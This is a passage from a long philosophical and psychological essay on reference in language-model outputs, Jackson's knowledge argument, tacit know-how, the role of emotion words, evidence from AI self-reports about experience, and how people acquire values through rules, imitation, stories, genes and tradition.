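They consider the reader's intentions the most promising of these. Their own suggestion is that the model may have intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if assuming that it has them is a good way to explain and predict its behavior. If we assume that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, we can predict how it would answer further questions about her. They take this as some evidence that GPT-4 has intentions, at least for anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true.

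There may be a simpler explanation. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name through a description, and Koch thinks language models could in principle do this too. If the phrase "Committee of Public Safety" refers derivatively, a description containing it could pick out Robespierre, and the new name could get its reference from that description. Something would still have to make "Marion Starlight" a name for whoever fits the description. In people, an intention does this, so the explanation solves only part of the problem.

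Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, takes a position between these. He denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication but holds that its outputs can still be meaningful and true or false. His subtitle indicates that he appeals to the intentions behind the model's design. He would therefore need an answer to Lederman and Mahowald's example of two teams that build the same model for different purposes. Baggio and Murphy reject the starting point in an "internalist" reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Internalists hold that meaning depends on what is in a speaker's mind, such as the role a concept plays in her reasoning, and not on the history of her words.

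Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that a model's words can inherit a history but thinks this explains too little. A chain leading back to Paris does not explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee suggests that referring to something means having a profile of descriptions, distinctions and ways of accepting correction. People build these profiles partly from perception and memory, while a model can acquire only a derivative version from the traces that people's dealings with the world have left in text. This helps explain why a model does more than copy a name when it uses "Paris". It also makes the standard for reference more like one for inference, and by that standard Luke would hardly refer to Peano.

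The dispute depends partly on how much one expects of reference. If a photocopied name refers, then most familiar names in a language model's output probably do too. But this kind of reference is so easy to achieve that it is very weak evidence that the model has a concept of Napoleon. Putnam's word "elm" also refers through a chain of earlier uses, but he could do more than refer to elms, such as wonder whether they were dying out.

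A sentence also isn't testimony just because its words refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if a model asserts nothing, a person who believes its output isn't taking anyone's word for it, though she may still learn something true. Reid's case for trusting people by default relied on their natural tendency to tell the truth, so it would not obviously apply to a model. She would need the kind of evidence Hume asked for, which means checking the model on questions she can answer herself and hoping it does as well on the others.

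## What words do not convey about experience

A person can learn what happened at Waterloo from a historian. It is harder to learn what a pineapple tastes like from someone else's description, as Locke pointed out in his *Essay*. He also imagined there a child who saw only black and white until he was a man, and held that such a person would have no idea of scarlet or green. Almost three hundred years later, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a similar character who had a scientific education.

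### What Mary learns

Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, described Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She learns everything physical there is to know about colour vision, such as which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the eye and how this leads someone to say "The sky is blue". Jackson thought she would obviously learn something about what it is like to see colours when she left the room, and concluded that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

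MIT's *The Knowledge argument against physicalism*, a handout for a philosophy course, sets out the steps roughly as follows:

1. Mary knows all the physical facts before she leaves the room.
2. If physicalism is true, she therefore knows all the facts, or can work them out.
3. When she leaves, she learns something she could not have known inside.
4. If she learns something, she learns a fact.
5. So there was a fact she could not have known inside, and physicalism is false.

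The argument matters even to people who don't care about physicalism because, if it is right, seeing red teaches Mary something that no lesson could. Most people seem to agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82% of respondents in one survey answered that Mary, while in the room, would not know what it is like to see red.

Readers who have always seen red may find it hard to imagine being Mary, but Jackson's example of Fred puts them in her position. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees only red. He can sort ripe tomatoes into two groups by colour, and he sorts them the same way after someone shuffles them. Even if scientists found out exactly how his eyes and brain do this, and Fred described the two colours at length, nobody else would know what the extra colour looks like.

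Mary makes two kinds of progress at once, and the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separated them with a variation on the story. Marianna also grows up without colours, but the first coloured things she sees are objects such as abstract paintings and chairs, and nobody tells her which colour is which. She can now wonder whether the sky looks to other people like a red slide or a blue slide in front of her, and she may guess wrong. She has gained a new way of thinking about colours before learning anything about which things have them, and this new way of thinking is the part of Mary's progress that bears on concepts.

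### A fact, an ability or a concept

David Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, denied that Mary learns a fact. His example was Vegemite, a yeast spread that many people have never tasted. He held that someone who tries it gains no information, in the sense that she cannot rule out any possibility that was open before. She gains abilities, such as recognising the taste, imagining it, and predicting whether she would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. "Lessons cannot impart these abilities", Lewis wrote, and he thought nobody should have expected them to. Laurence Nemirow had already proposed something similar, that knowing what an experience is like is knowing how to imagine having it.

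Lewis compared people to a machine with two parts. One part stores information and reasons with it. The other makes a template of each pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. The machine could store a complete description of a pattern and still have no template for it, because nothing in it turns descriptions into templates.

One objection is that people can have the ability to imagine an experience without knowing what it is like. Earl Conee imagined Martha, who is very good at visualising shades between those she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red, both of which she has seen. She can then imagine cherry red, but she doesn't know what it is like until she does. Another objection is that people can reason with what they learned from an experience. Brian Loar pointed to thoughts of the form "if pains feel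 like this, then...", which seem to need a concept of how pain feels and not just a skill.

Loar himself thought Mary gains a new concept of something she already knew about. MIT's handout explains this with a chemist locked in a room who knows that H₂O comes out of taps but may still have to find out that water does, even though these are the same fact. Loar thought Mary's new concept was an ability to recognise experiences of red when she has them. *Reducing the Phenomenal*, a post on a philosophy blog, objects that people can only recognise what they have experienced before, so this ability can't explain what Mary thinks when she sees a colour for the first time.

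David Papineau's *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* offers an account that avoids this problem. When someone sees an unfamiliar bird in her garden, she stores a sensory template of it, which becomes active again when she sees or imagines the bird. She can attach information about the bird to the template, such as that it eats seeds. She can also use the template to think about her experience of seeing the bird, by attaching different information, such as that the experience stops when she closes her eyes. Philosophers call a concept used in this second way a phenomenal concept. Mary has no template for red until she sees something red, so before then she can think about the experience in scientific terms but lacks the phenomenal concept.

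Papineau regards this as a contingent fact about human beings. If people were born with templates for colours, Mary could have imagined red in her room. He also suggests that language let people think about things they have never perceived, by keeping information about them in a kind of mental file with no template. Nearly everything in Mary's lessons about red would be in such a file.

Daniel Dennett denied that Mary learns anything when she first sees colour. He thought people underestimate what it means to know everything physical and instead imagine someone who merely knows a lot. He argued that if someone tried to trick Mary with a blue banana, she would notice that it was the wrong colour. He also described RoboMary, a robot whose colour vision is restricted to shades of grey. RoboMary works out what state seeing a red tomato would put her in, then adjusts her own circuits to match.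 She then knows what seeing red is like without having seen it.

In *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, Torin Alter replies that RoboMary doesn't deduce what red is like, but changes herself into someone who knows. He compares two ways of learning what the angles of a trapezoid add up to. One person proves it from Euclid's axioms, and another uses a device that puts her brain into the state of someone who knows the answer. Dennett called this distinction "improbable and extravagant", but it seems important to what readers can learn from a book, because RoboMary uses a description as instructions for rebuilding herself, which no human reader can do.

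Alter accepts that someone could know what red is like without having seen it, for example if a bolt of lightning happened to rearrange Mary's brain into the right state. Experience is therefore not the only possible source of this knowledge, but it doesn't follow that words are a source too. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson later decided that his own argument fails because the redness of red things can in principle be deduced from enough physical information. Even if he is right, no actual person could carry out the deduction.

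### Pineapple and colour

The three tests of having a concept give different results for people who lack an experience:

| | Recognition | Inference | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who has never tasted pineapple | Could identify the fruit by sight, but probably not by its flavour | Passes | Passes |
| A blind expert on colour | Cannot identify colours by sight, but could use an instrument that announces them | Passes, and does better than most sighted people | Passes |

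The man who has never tasted pineapple has a good concept of pineapples but a poor one of their taste. Locke conceded that comparisons with familiar tastes would help, and they might even let the man recognise the taste, much as Hume's man could imagine the missing shade of blue. The blind expert has no colour experiences to compare, so comparisons can't help her in this way.

Some real experts have been close to her position. Knut Nordby described himself in *Vision in a Complete Achromat* as both a vision scientist and a complete achromat, a person who sees no colours. People born blind can also infer a good deal about colour, as the studies of stop signs and fairy tale books showed.

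The philosopher Gilbert Harman claimed that a person born blind lacks the full concept of red. Whether this is right depends on what "full" requires. Derek Ball and Michael Tye argue that even Mary has all the relevant concepts before she leaves her room, because she can defer to other people, like Burge's patient who thought he had arthritis in his thigh. She can already wonder what seeing red is like, and presumably she later finds out. Alter replied that she has the concept only by deference and masters it when she sees red. This seems sensible, and it means the blind expert has the concept of red but has not mastered it.

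### Choosing an experience in advance

People also have to make decisions about experiences they have not had. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that becoming a parent is like leaving Mary's room in that nobody can know what it will be like for her until she does it. Becoming a parent can also change what a person cares about. A common way to choose rationally is to consider how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Paul argued that someone can't do this by imagining life with her own child, because she can't know how good that life would be for her. She can't get this knowledge from other parents' descriptions, just as Mary couldn't learn from her lessons what seeing color is like.

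A natural reply is that people can find out how good something is without knowing what it is like. Nobody needs to have had a kidney stone to have good reason to avoid one. Richard Pettigrew suggested treating the value of an unfamiliar experience as one more thing to be uncertain about. Suppose a woman rates her present life at 6 out of 10. From the reports of people like her, she estimates a 60% chance that she would rate life as a parent at 9 and a 40% chance that she would rate it at 3. Its expected value is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6, which is slightly better than her present life. She can calculate this without knowing what a 9 would feel like. (The numbers are invented.)

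Someone learning about an experience from other people's reports would have to be careful about which reports she used. In 2004, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked 909 working women in Texas to recall the previous day and rate how they had felt during each activity. On average, they felt less positive while looking after their children than while cooking or watching television. The same women might well have said that their children were the best thing in their lives, and both reports could be true.

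Paul's stronger point is that parents' reports come from people whom parenthood has already changed. A mother who would never go back to her old life is judging it partly by values she acquired with her child. A woman can learn from testimony that she will probably come to share these values, but not whether she should give them any weight now. She would still face this difficulty if she could experience a day of parenthood in advance, so it doesn't come from the limits of words.

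### Learning how to do something

If Lewis is right, Mary gains a kind of know-how. But she can learn what red looks like in a moment, while most practical skills, such as riding a bicycle, take repeated attempts.

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) argued that knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts about it. If people always had to consult a rule before doing something skilfully, they would also need a rule for consulting rules, since they can do that badly too, for instance by choosing the wrong one. Consulting that second rule well would require a third, and so on without end, so nobody would ever act.

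Michael Polanyi used cycling as an example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall has to steer into a curve. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so at half the speed the curve has to be four times as sharp. Most cyclists have never heard this rule, and knowing it would not keep a beginner upright. Memory research also separates skill from remembered facts. In the 1960s, Brenda Milner described a patient, H.M., who could not form lasting memories of events after brain surgery. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember having practised.

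In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Ryle that a person who knows how to cycle knows a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way for her to cycle. However, they added that she must think of it in a practical way. A book can state the fact but seems to leave out this practical way of thinking about it.

Text can also leave out some of what experts know in highly technical subjects. In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins reported on scientists trying to build a new kind of laser. None of them succeeded using only published articles, and those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Some of this contact was presumably talk, so the study is better evidence of the limits of text than of the limits of language.

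### Feelings that words may help to form

In these examples, words leave out part of the experience, but they may also affect which experiences people have. In a book of maxims first published in 1665, François de La Rochefoucauld wrote that some people would never have been in love if they had never heard of love.

The idea that people would not fall in love if they had never heard of it is more plausible for some people than for everyone. In 1992, William Jankowiak and Edward Fischer looked for signs of romantic love in anthropologists' accounts of 166 societies and found them in 147, so romantic love is probably not an invention of European literature. But the signs included love songs and stories, so people in many of these societies had heard of love too.

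In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people are born able to feel pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or worked up, but without ready-made circuits for emotions such as anger and fear. The brain has to interpret what is happening in the body using concepts from past experience, so a pounding heart might become fear before an operation and excitement before a race. Emotion words help children acquire these concepts. Anger at a rude driver and anger at a jar that won't open may have little in common physically, but a child who hears the same word for both learns to group them.

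Some of the evidence comes from people whose grasp of word meanings has been weakened. In 2006, Kristen Lindquist and colleagues had people repeat a word such as "anger" 30 times, which temporarily weakens its meaning. They were then less accurate at judging whether two faces showed the same emotion. In 2014, Lindquist and colleagues studied three patients with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. The patients sorted photographs of faces into pleasant, unpleasant and neutral piles, and did not separate anger from fear or sadness.

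These experiments tested how people see emotion in others, which may differ from how they feel it. A 2008 experiment by Lindquist and Barrett is more relevant. They made some participants think about fear and made some feel unpleasant and agitated. Those who received both treatments became more reluctant to take risks, as frightened people usually are. This suggests that the concept of fear helped turn a bad feeling into fear, though avoiding risks is only an indirect sign of what someone feels.

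Other psychologists think that people inherit a small set of basic emotions, whatever words they learn. Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen tested Fore people in New Guinea who had had little contact with outsiders. They told participants short stories, such as one about a man whose child has died, and asked them to pick the matching face. The Fore usually chose the face that Americans would, although adults often failed to tell fear from surprise. Barrett objects that the stories and the small choice of faces made the task too easy.

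She has a harder time explaining a 2011 study by Disa Sauter and colleagues. Speakers of Yucatec Maya do not use separate words for angry and disgusted faces, but they told the two apart as sharply as German speakers did. In 2009, David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham reported that judo athletes who were born blind, and so could not have copied expressions by sight, made much the same faces as sighted athletes when they won or lost. Jaak Panksepp added evidence from animals, which show what looks like rage or fear when researchers stimulate particular parts of their brains.

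Barrett can reply that faces and attacks are behaviour, and that none of these studies measured feelings. She also holds that people can have a concept without a word for it. In her favour, Erika Siegel and colleagues' 2018 review of 202 studies found no consistent pattern of bodily changes, such as in heart rate, for each emotion. But each emotion could still have a distinctive pattern in the brain.

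The anthropologist Robert Levy reported in *Tahitians* (1973) that people who had suffered a loss, and had no ordinary word for sadness, said they felt tired or ill. Ekman could say that they were sad without knowing it, while Barrett could say that they had a different experience. It is hard to see what evidence would settle this, since the people could only describe how they felt in the words they had.

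The evidence doesn't support the claim that people cannot feel an emotion without a word for it. English speakers who learn the word "Schadenfreude" have probably already felt the emotion. But a word can make people notice a feeling, expect it and tell it apart from others, and that may be enough for La Rochefoucauld's maxim to be true.

### Reports of inner life

People describe even their most private experiences in inherited words. Someone who calls a pain "stabbing" has probably never been stabbed, and learned the description from others. A language model's training text contains an enormous number of these descriptions, so the model can produce a convincing account of toothache or grief whether or not it feels anything. For example, GPT-4 commented on the instruction manuals it had "seen."

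We can put this in terms of probability. A report is good evidence of an experience if it would be much more likely with the experience than without it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a language model has feelings. She estimates that it would write a moving description of grief 95% of the time if it had feelings, and 90% of the time if it had none. Reading such a description should then raise her estimate only to about 10.5%. (These numbers are invented too.)

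Human reports are usually much better evidence. A child learns to say "it hurts" when she has fallen over and is crying, and people who aren't in pain seldom say they are. Her listeners also have bodies like hers and know what usually makes them say it.

This argument removes one reason for believing that language models have experiences, but it doesn't show that they have none. A model that did have experiences would have learned from the same text, and would probably describe them in the same words. A model's denials are also weak evidence, because developers can use post-training to make it deny having feelings or claim to have them.

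Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner suggested one of several proposed ways round this problem in 2017, which is to keep a system from learning anything about consciousness from people before it is tested. If it still came up with ideas such as a mind leaving its body, it could hardly have copied them. The training text of current language models already contains such ideas, and removing them would be very difficult because novels, medical notes and ordinary conversation are full of references to what people feel.

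In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models to answer questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check, such as how they would respond to a particular prompt. If a model learned to do this well in general, its answers to questions about experience might deserve more weight. But a model could be accurate about how it works and still be wrong about whether it feels anything.

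In a more direct test in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, an AI company, altered a model's internal numbers to represent a particular concept and then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that a model's reports can depend on its internal state and not only on familiar phrases. Lindsey did not claim that the result shows feeling, and such dependence isn't enough to establish it, since a thermostat's display also depends on its internal state.

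Another approach ignores what a system writes about itself. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a workspace that makes information available to many parts of a system at once. They checked several systems of the time for these features and found no strong candidate for consciousness. Their method avoids the problem of a system's borrowed words, but it relies on theories that scientists developed largely by comparing people's brain activity when they report seeing something and when they don't.

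## Where values come from

A child can learn that her society disapproves of lying, just as she learns which side of the road it drives on, and still lie when it suits her. To hold the value herself, she has to care about telling the truth, for instance by feeling guilty when she doesn't. Similarly, an anthropologist may know the rules of a blood feud better than the families involved and still think the feud is wrong. Much of the evidence on how people acquire values only shows how they learn what others expect. Whether someone is justified in holding a value is a separate question, since people have sincerely held terrible values because of how their parents raised them.

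### Working out a rule from examples

Adults seldom tell children exactly whom a rule applies to. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and children in which explicit moral instruction was rare and usually amounted to "no!" or "don't!". Children therefore have to infer a lot from a few examples.

Partington and colleagues studied such inferences with 480 adults. Most of them saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. In a video, four ribbon-wearers from the same group were each described as breaking the rule by wearing one. Participants then decided whether the rule also applied to others, including ribbon-wearers in the other group. The group that supplied the examples made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the island's inhabitants,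 depending on the participant.

The size of the group matters because of what statisticians call the size principle. If the rule covers everyone and the examples are a random selection, four Glerks in a row would be a strange coincidence on an island where only 20% of people are Glerks. It would be much less strange if 80% were. Let s be the group's share of the population and n the number of examples. If the rule covers only Glerks, all n examples are certain to be Glerks. If it covers everyone, the probability of this is sⁿ. A learner who starts out thinking that both rules are equally likely should therefore end up with:

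P(rule covers only this group) = 1 / (1 + sⁿ)

With four examples, all from one group, the probability that the rule covers only that group is 99.8% when the group is a fifth of the population and 71% when it is four fifths. The next table gives the probability that the rule covers everyone and how often participants applied it to the other group.

| Group's share of the island | Probability that the rule covers everyone | Participants who applied it to the other group |
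|---|---|---|
| 20% | Less than 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

Participants responded to group size in the right direction, but they applied the rule to everyone much more often than the formula predicts. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a bias towards inclusive rules, but a fixed bias does not fit the data well. The formula would match participants' answers only if they started with odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of an inclusive rule in the first row, but only a little over 2 to 1 in the last. Some participants may have paid little attention to group sizes.

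The researchers also tested 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds limited the rule to one group in 33% of usable trials when that group was small, compared with 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both cases. This counts against the idea that children automatically assume a rule applies only within one group.

A general statement about what a group does can lead children to infer what its members should do. Partington and colleagues describe experiments in which Steven Roberts and colleagues told children that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks another. Most of the children said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries, although nobody had mentioned a rule.

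Shaun Nichols also uses the size principle to explain why most people take "don't steal" to forbid stealing, not to require them to prevent other people's thefts (May 2023, *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*). The examples children hear are nearly all of someone doing something, so the narrower rule fits them better. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues first proposed this account in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), and found that people could infer a rule of this kind from a single example. One example seems too little to learn from unless people already expect such rules. Ayars and Nichols, in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017), suggest that people learn this expectation from all the other rules they know, though it could also be innate.

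The island experiment is about learning what others require. Participants worked out the rule about ribbons, but presumably none came to think wearing a ribbon was wrong.

### Copying steps without knowing their purpose

People also learn how to behave by copying, often more faithfully than they need to. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor used both necessary and useless actions to get a reward out of it. Most of the children and adults who watched then copied every useless action, although they did not know they were in an experiment and had not been asked to copy anything. Psychologists call this overimitation. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten found that chimpanzees skipped useless actions when the puzzle box was transparent, while young children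 still copied them.

Older children seem to copy useless actions partly for social reasons. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects. Among the older children, this copying, known as overimitation, depended on whether the demonstrator was there in person or on video. Overimitation also increased with age, which makes it less likely that children copy because they wrongly think the actions do something, an explanation that *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls causal confusion. Such confusion should decrease as children learn how things work.

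Children sometimes treat unnecessary steps as part of the proper way to do something. In 2013, Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy reported that three- and five-year-olds objected when a puppet left such steps out, especially if an adult had presented the procedure as a named activity. Objecting to someone else's mistake is closer to holding a norm than copying is. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, theorists of cultural evolution think faithful copying lets children acquire conventions and rituals they could hardly discover alone. This kind of learning requires little language and no text.

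In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that faithful copying can also save lives. His best-known example is manioc (cassava), a root containing substances that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the bitter varieties, separate the liquid and boil it, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Just boiling the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, so a cook who experimented might conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. But skipping them would do harm that could take years to appear.

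The chemistry supports Henrich. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling, baking or frying fresh cassava usually leaves at least half of the cyanide. *Millipedes as Food for Humans*, which compares several foods containing cyanide, notes that boiling alone does not make the bitter varieties safe. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes the consequences in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where researchers have linked a diet of bitter cassava to konzo, a disease that suddenly paralyses the legs. Even healthy schoolchildren in the affected areas show cognitive impairment.

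How much the cooks know is less clear. They must know something of the danger, because Amazonian farmers distinguish bitter from sweet varieties and cook only the sweet ones in soups. Henrich must therefore mean that they don't know what each step is for. People may also know the right procedure but be unable to follow it. Researchers have linked outbreaks of konzo to food shortages, when hungry families shorten the processing.

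Manioc processing shows that a tradition can contain knowledge that none of its followers could state. But a tradition's survival is good evidence of its usefulness only if a harmful version would have died out, and harmful practices can survive for a long time. European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years. A custom that harms wives can last just as long if it suits husbands and they have the power to enforce it.

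### Stories and scriptures

Stories can show what honesty or courage looks like in a particular situation, which a rule often leaves out. Experiments suggest that a single story can change behaviour a little, but later studies have not confirmed many of the best-known findings.

In 2013, David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that people who had just read a few pages of literary fiction were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes than people who had read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues repeated the experiment with 792 people in 2016 and found no advantage, and a large project to replicate social science experiments also failed to find one in 2018. Also in 2018, David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 experiments on fiction and social understanding. They found an average improvement of about 0.15 standard deviations, so the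 typical fiction reader would do better than about 56% of the comparison group instead of 50%. People who read a lot of fiction tend to score higher on such tests, but this may be partly because people who are interested in others choose to read more novels.

Reading other people's emotions is also different from caring about them, since swindlers need that skill too. In 2014, Kang Lee and colleagues measured conduct more directly. They told children aged three to seven not to peek at a toy, left them alone with it, then read them a story before asking whether they had peeked. Children who heard about George Washington admitting that he had cut down a cherry tree were more likely to confess. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which lying has bad consequences, made no difference. Washington is praised for his honesty in the story, and the effect disappeared when the researchers changed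 the ending so that he lied and was punished.

There is less experimental evidence on scripture. In 2007, Brad Bushman and colleagues had students read a violent story and told some of them that it came from the Bible. Half the students read a version with a verse in which God approved of the violence. Students who thought the story was biblical, or who read that God approved, later gave an opponent louder blasts of noise in a game. The same year, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan reported that people gave more money to a stranger after unscrambling sentences containing religious words. In 2015, Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough found no such effect with about 650 participants.

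All these experiments tested the effects of a few minutes' exposure. A believer may hear the same parables for decades, discuss them with people she admires and see others try to live by them. Such short experiments can't show how much this affects her, and comparing believers with non-believers would make it hard to separate the effects of the text from those of the community.

### Moral and conventional rules

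Children don't seem to get all their values from being told. Parents forbid both hitting and eating with one's fingers, but Elliot Turiel and other psychologists have found since the 1970s that children don't treat all rules alike. In a typical interview, a researcher asks a child whether it would be all right to hit someone, or to wear pyjamas to school, if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three or four tend to say that hitting would still be wrong but pyjamas would be fine.

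Larry Nucci found a similar distinction among young Amish people. All of them said working on Sunday would be acceptable if God had made no rule against it, but more than 80% said hitting would still be wrong. They seem to have learned the Sunday rule as a command, and to think hitting is wrong for some other reason.

Turiel thought children learn to tell moral rules from conventions mostly through their own experience. A child who gets hit knows that it hurts, and one who hits can see the other child cry, but wearing pyjamas has no similar effect. According to May, Nichols thinks learners rely more on other people, by noticing how much they agree. A child who hears everyone condemn stealing concludes that it is wrong everywhere, while disagreement about marrying cousins suggests a rule that varies. An Australian child similarly learns from films that July is not winter everywhere. Both explanations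 could be partly right.

The distinction between moral rules and conventions may not be the same in every culture. In 1987, Richard Shweder and colleagues reported that Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar considered it seriously wrong, not just unconventional, for a widow to eat fish. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these people were still judging by harm, because they believed that eating fish would harm the widow and offend her husband's spirit. This reply is plausible, but it implies that people can learn from tradition what counts as harm, even if nobody has to teach them that harm is bad.

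Researchers study babies to find out what people value before anyone could have taught them much. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between those two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

Later results have been much weaker. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, received detailed advice from Hamlin and still found that only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a joint replication by 37 laboratories, included 567 infants in its final analysis. Those who watched the helper and hinderer chose the helper 49% of the time. The researchers concluded that any preference in the hill experiment is weaker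 than the original study suggested, develops later or doesn't exist.

Hamlin's group has since reported better results with a different scene. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants puppets that either returned a lost ball or took it away. The infants looked longer at the puppet that had always helped. When a puppet acted out of character in one of the five scenes, the results were mixed or negative. Woo and colleagues also cite an analysis of many earlier studies, which found an overall preference for helpers even with the failures included. Such an analysis can be misleading if researchers published successes more readily than failures, whereas the 37 laboratories had committed to their plan in advance.

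Even a reliable preference for helpers would not show that babies have moral values. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* raises the possibility that infants see helping as a sign of a close relationship rather than of the helper's goodness. People have also been helping an eleven-month-old for almost a year, so a preference at that age need not be innate.

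### Genes, families and shared values

Twins provide evidence about why members of the same society have different values. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar environments, any extra similarity between identical twins should come from genes. Suppose, for illustration, that attitudes correlate at 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins. The difference of 0.2 reflects half the effect of genes, so genes account for 40% of the variation in attitudes. Subtracting this 0.4 from the identical twins' correlation of 0.6 leaves 20% for family background. The remaining 40% comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

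In 2014, Peter Hatemi and colleagues combined data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and attributed about 40% of the variation in political ideology to genes. The genetic share depends on age. In 2005, Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult male twins in Minnesota how religious they were and how religious they had been as children. Genes accounted for 12% of the variation in childhood religiousness, and family background for 56%. For adulthood, the figures were 44% and 18%. The men may have remembered their childhoods inaccurately, but the change makes sense, since parents no longer decide whether their grown children go to church.

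Parents may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would make genes seem more important than they are. Adoption studies avoid this problem. Emily Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families in 2021, when the children were over 30. Both the parents' genes and the upbringing they provided influenced most of the political attitudes measured. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, and upbringing mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism.

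These figures divide up the differences between people, so they don't measure how much of a person's values came from her culture. A value that everyone in a society shares produces no differences to divide. Suppose a study of Icelanders found that genes explained half the variation in vocabulary size. That would not mean half of their Icelandic was genetic, because they all learned the language from other people. Similarly, if everyone in a country condemned slavery, a twin study there would find no variation in that view to explain, even if everyone had learned it from parents and schools.

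Twin studies can miss what changes a whole population's values over time. Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Genes can't have changed that much in two or three generations, so something in what Americans learned from each other must have changed. Twin studies in 1958 and 2021 could still have found the same heritability for this attitude.

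### Tradition and individual judgement

People who discover that they inherited a value may wonder whether to keep it. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the politician Edmund Burke advised them to trust it. He thought each person's stock of reason was small, and that people did better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". The manioc cook illustrates his point, since she would be unwise to drop a step just because she could see no reason for it.

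Immanuel Kant had argued the opposite in his essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). He urged people to use their own understanding, and mocked those who let a book replace their understanding and a pastor replace their conscience. Thomas Paine, replying to Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791), objected that the dead have no right to govern the living. Burke's argument is also weaker for morality than for cooking. A poisonous recipe harms everyone who eats the food, so it has some chance of dying out, but the people who benefit from an unjust custom often decide whether to keep it.

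In *Truth and Method* (1960), the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that nobody can do quite what Kant asked. A person needs expectations to understand anything, and she inherits most of them. Gadamer called them prejudices, meaning judgements made in advance. She can revise a particular prejudice when a text or another person surprises her, but she can't set them all aside at once. Jürgen Habermas objected that a tradition can disguise the power of some people over others, and that its members need a way to criticise it. Gadamer replied that such criticism also draws on what the critics inherited.

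In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre defined a living tradition as an argument that continues over generations, partly about what the tradition is for. He later argued that people can judge by their own standards that their tradition has failed, and that a rival tradition explains the failure better than their own does. He regarded the Enlightenment's ideal of neutral reason as another tradition.

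MacIntyre also warned that moral language can outlast the way of life in which people learned to apply it. He asked readers to imagine a catastrophe that destroys science. Later generations find parts of books, memorise them and use words such as "mass" correctly in sentences, but they have lost the experiments and theories that gave those words their meaning. He thought modern people were in a similar position with words such as "duty". The warning is useful, though it may exaggerate how coherent earlier moralities were.

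The recent change in American attitudes to gay people fits neither Burke nor Kant very well. May points out that these attitudes improved quickly across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so parents teaching their children new rules can't be the main explanation. He thinks many people found out that a relative or friend they already loved was gay, and could not reconcile this with condemning gay people in general. If so, they judged for themselves when they rejected an inherited value, but they relied on another inherited value, loyalty to their family, as well as on their own experience.

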